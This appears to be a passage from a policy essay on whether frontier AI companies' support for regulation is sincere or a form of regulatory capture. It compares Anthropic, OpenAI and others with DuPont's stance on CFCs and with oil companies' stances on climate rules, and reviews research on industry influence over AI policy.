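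The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

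This protects startups better than mid-sized challengers. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion. The research threshold could also apply to a well-funded company before it has much to sell.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. In response, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) argues that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation supports both sides, because flying is very safe but two companies make most of the world's large airliners.

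#### Two kinds of capture

Entrenchment is only one form of regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company that wins a weak law has captured policy as much as one that uses a strict law to keep out competitors, but a company that persuades a government to adopt a good law has not.

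The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought developers were not yet seeking such an advantage because they had not found a way to make money from their products. Another said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost billions.

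The first reason no longer holds because developers now earn a great deal of money, so entrenchment deserves more attention than the experts gave it. The second reason still partly holds. State bills that have failed or lost their strictest provisions suggest that weak rules remain the more likely outcome. Most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually open to capture because it changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers depend on those companies for expertise.

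#### What DuPont gave up

Anthropic least resembles DuPont in what it would give up. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs, while Anthropic intends to keep building ever more powerful models and wants rules for releasing them. BP in 1997 is a closer match, since it broke with its industry but still planned to sell more oil. Anthropic's proposals still have value because good testing could prevent a disaster, which BP's promises about its own operations could not.

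### What each company's support is worth

The table applies the same test to the main companies as to the oil companies that endorsed a carbon tax.

| Company | What it has asked for | What it would give up | Record when a rule was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside testing and government power to block models | The final say over its own releases | Endorsed SB 53 before passage, then drafted a federal bill weaker than its June proposals |
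| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety requirements | Some freedom in testing and release | Opposed SB 1047 and welcomed SB 53 once signed |
| Google and Meta | Federal action to block state AI rules | Little | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | One light national framework | Little | Fought the original RAISE Act and criticized SB 53 |

Anthropic has offered to give up the most, but its record is mixed. In June it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Amodei wanted the government to authorize and inspect any private testers, and to have the power to block models if it judged their risks unacceptable after outside testing. The draft bill that leaked in October was weaker on both points. It left testers unlicensed and made the government prove its case in court.

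Anthropic may have weakened the bill to win votes. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favoritism, which a court could provide. But the change made the rule less burdensome for Anthropic just as the company was turning a proposal into legal text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that private testers must have government approval and that a federal bill without such minimum conditions should not override any state law on frontier AI. The draft seems to fail that standard.

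OpenAI's support is newer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. Supporting regulation when the government is already acting is riskier for a company than supporting a bill that has no chance of passing, but it can also be an attempt to get better terms. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests in meetings on the next bill will be better evidence of their positions than their essays.

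### Comparisons with tobacco and oil

Most published comparisons between AI and older industries concern tactics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Abdalla and Abdalla, compares how tobacco and technology companies funded academic research as public opinion turned against them and the threat of legislation grew. It concedes that the analogy is imperfect and says that one purpose is to use readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. The comparison can help readers spot tactics, such as companies paying for the conferences that discuss their products, but it cannot show that AI is as harmful as cigarettes.

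*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) invites readers to guess which quotations come from recent debates on AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations are strikingly similar, but people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right. The paper makes a stronger point about conflicts of interest, reporting that five of the 17 people who wrote an article on AI policy had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

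The most systematic attempt to compare AI companies with earlier industries is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which draws on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 ways an industry can capture policy. The researchers found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about inconsistent rules, which are similar to the patchwork argument, appeared in only 7 percent, perhaps because most of the articles predate the 2025 fight over state AI laws.

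Their count depends heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The count also depends on judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two people reading each article had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list also includes ignoring existing laws, which is misconduct but not necessarily capture. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics changed any policy.

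Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry's political spending to that of oil and drug companies, though it considers the cryptocurrency industry the closest model. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. This total is good evidence of how much the industry cares about policy, but it combines donors on opposite sides. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026), Public Citizen also generalized about the industry in August, when it accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation. The charge is fair to companies that fought binding rules, but less fair to those that asked for them.

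None of this work gives much attention to why companies in the same industry take different sides. The split among oil companies over Kyoto or among utilities over the 2009 climate bill is a better guide to that question than the tobacco industry.

### Where both analogies fail

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dlal called the Montreal Protocol an exceptionally easy case and a misleading model for AI. A reply pointed out that AI also has only a handful of leading developers, all in one country. The reply is right about concentration, and having fewer companies makes them easier to monitor. But concentration did not make oil companies accept controls, and AI has several features that neither the CFC industry nor the fossil fuel industry had.

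AI changes faster than CFCs did. Thirteen years passed between the theory that CFCs destroy ozone and the Montreal Protocol, and CFC-12 was the same molecule throughout. According to Amodei, AI models wrote most of the leading companies' code by June 2026, but could barely program four years earlier. A law's thresholds can therefore be out of date before it takes effect. Companies' positions also change quickly, so their stance in 2026 is a poor guide to what they will want in 2028.

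Harm from AI is also harder to establish than harm from CFCs was. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone even while they disagreed about its cause. Amodei considers the cybersecurity danger from AI already real but writes that biological risks "may soon follow". He also thinks that detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks. A company that asks for more time may therefore be sincere.

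A company's promise to act on later evidence can be empty if the company judges the evidence itself, as DuPont did with CFCs. An AI law could avoid this problem by stating in advance which test results would trigger stricter rules and requiring someone outside the company to run the tests.

Governments also want powerful AI for their own security, which was never true of CFCs. Oil is a closer comparison, since governments have long protected their energy supplies. Security concerns can lead a government to shield AI companies from regulation. But they can also lead it to intervene suddenly, as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, so a company can't count on predictable treatment in return for helping write a safety law.

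Finally, some important competitors are in China. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would give China an edge, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Opponents of Kyoto made a similar argument about countries the treaty did not bind. The argument is stronger for AI, because a rival country could gain a military advantage as well as sales. American law can restrict what Chinese companies sell in the United States, but not what they train in China or publish for anyone to download.

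Export controls on chips give the United States some influence over Chinese developers, although the Washington Examiner article argues that they have pushed China to build up its own chip industry. China's position on AI limits could also change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety advocates can learn from climate policy, says that many climate advocates long saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. It might still reject limits on AI, since selling solar panels is profitable and limiting training might not be. DuPont supported CFC controls once it was assured that its European competitors would gain no advantage, and no American AI company can yet get a similar assurance about China.
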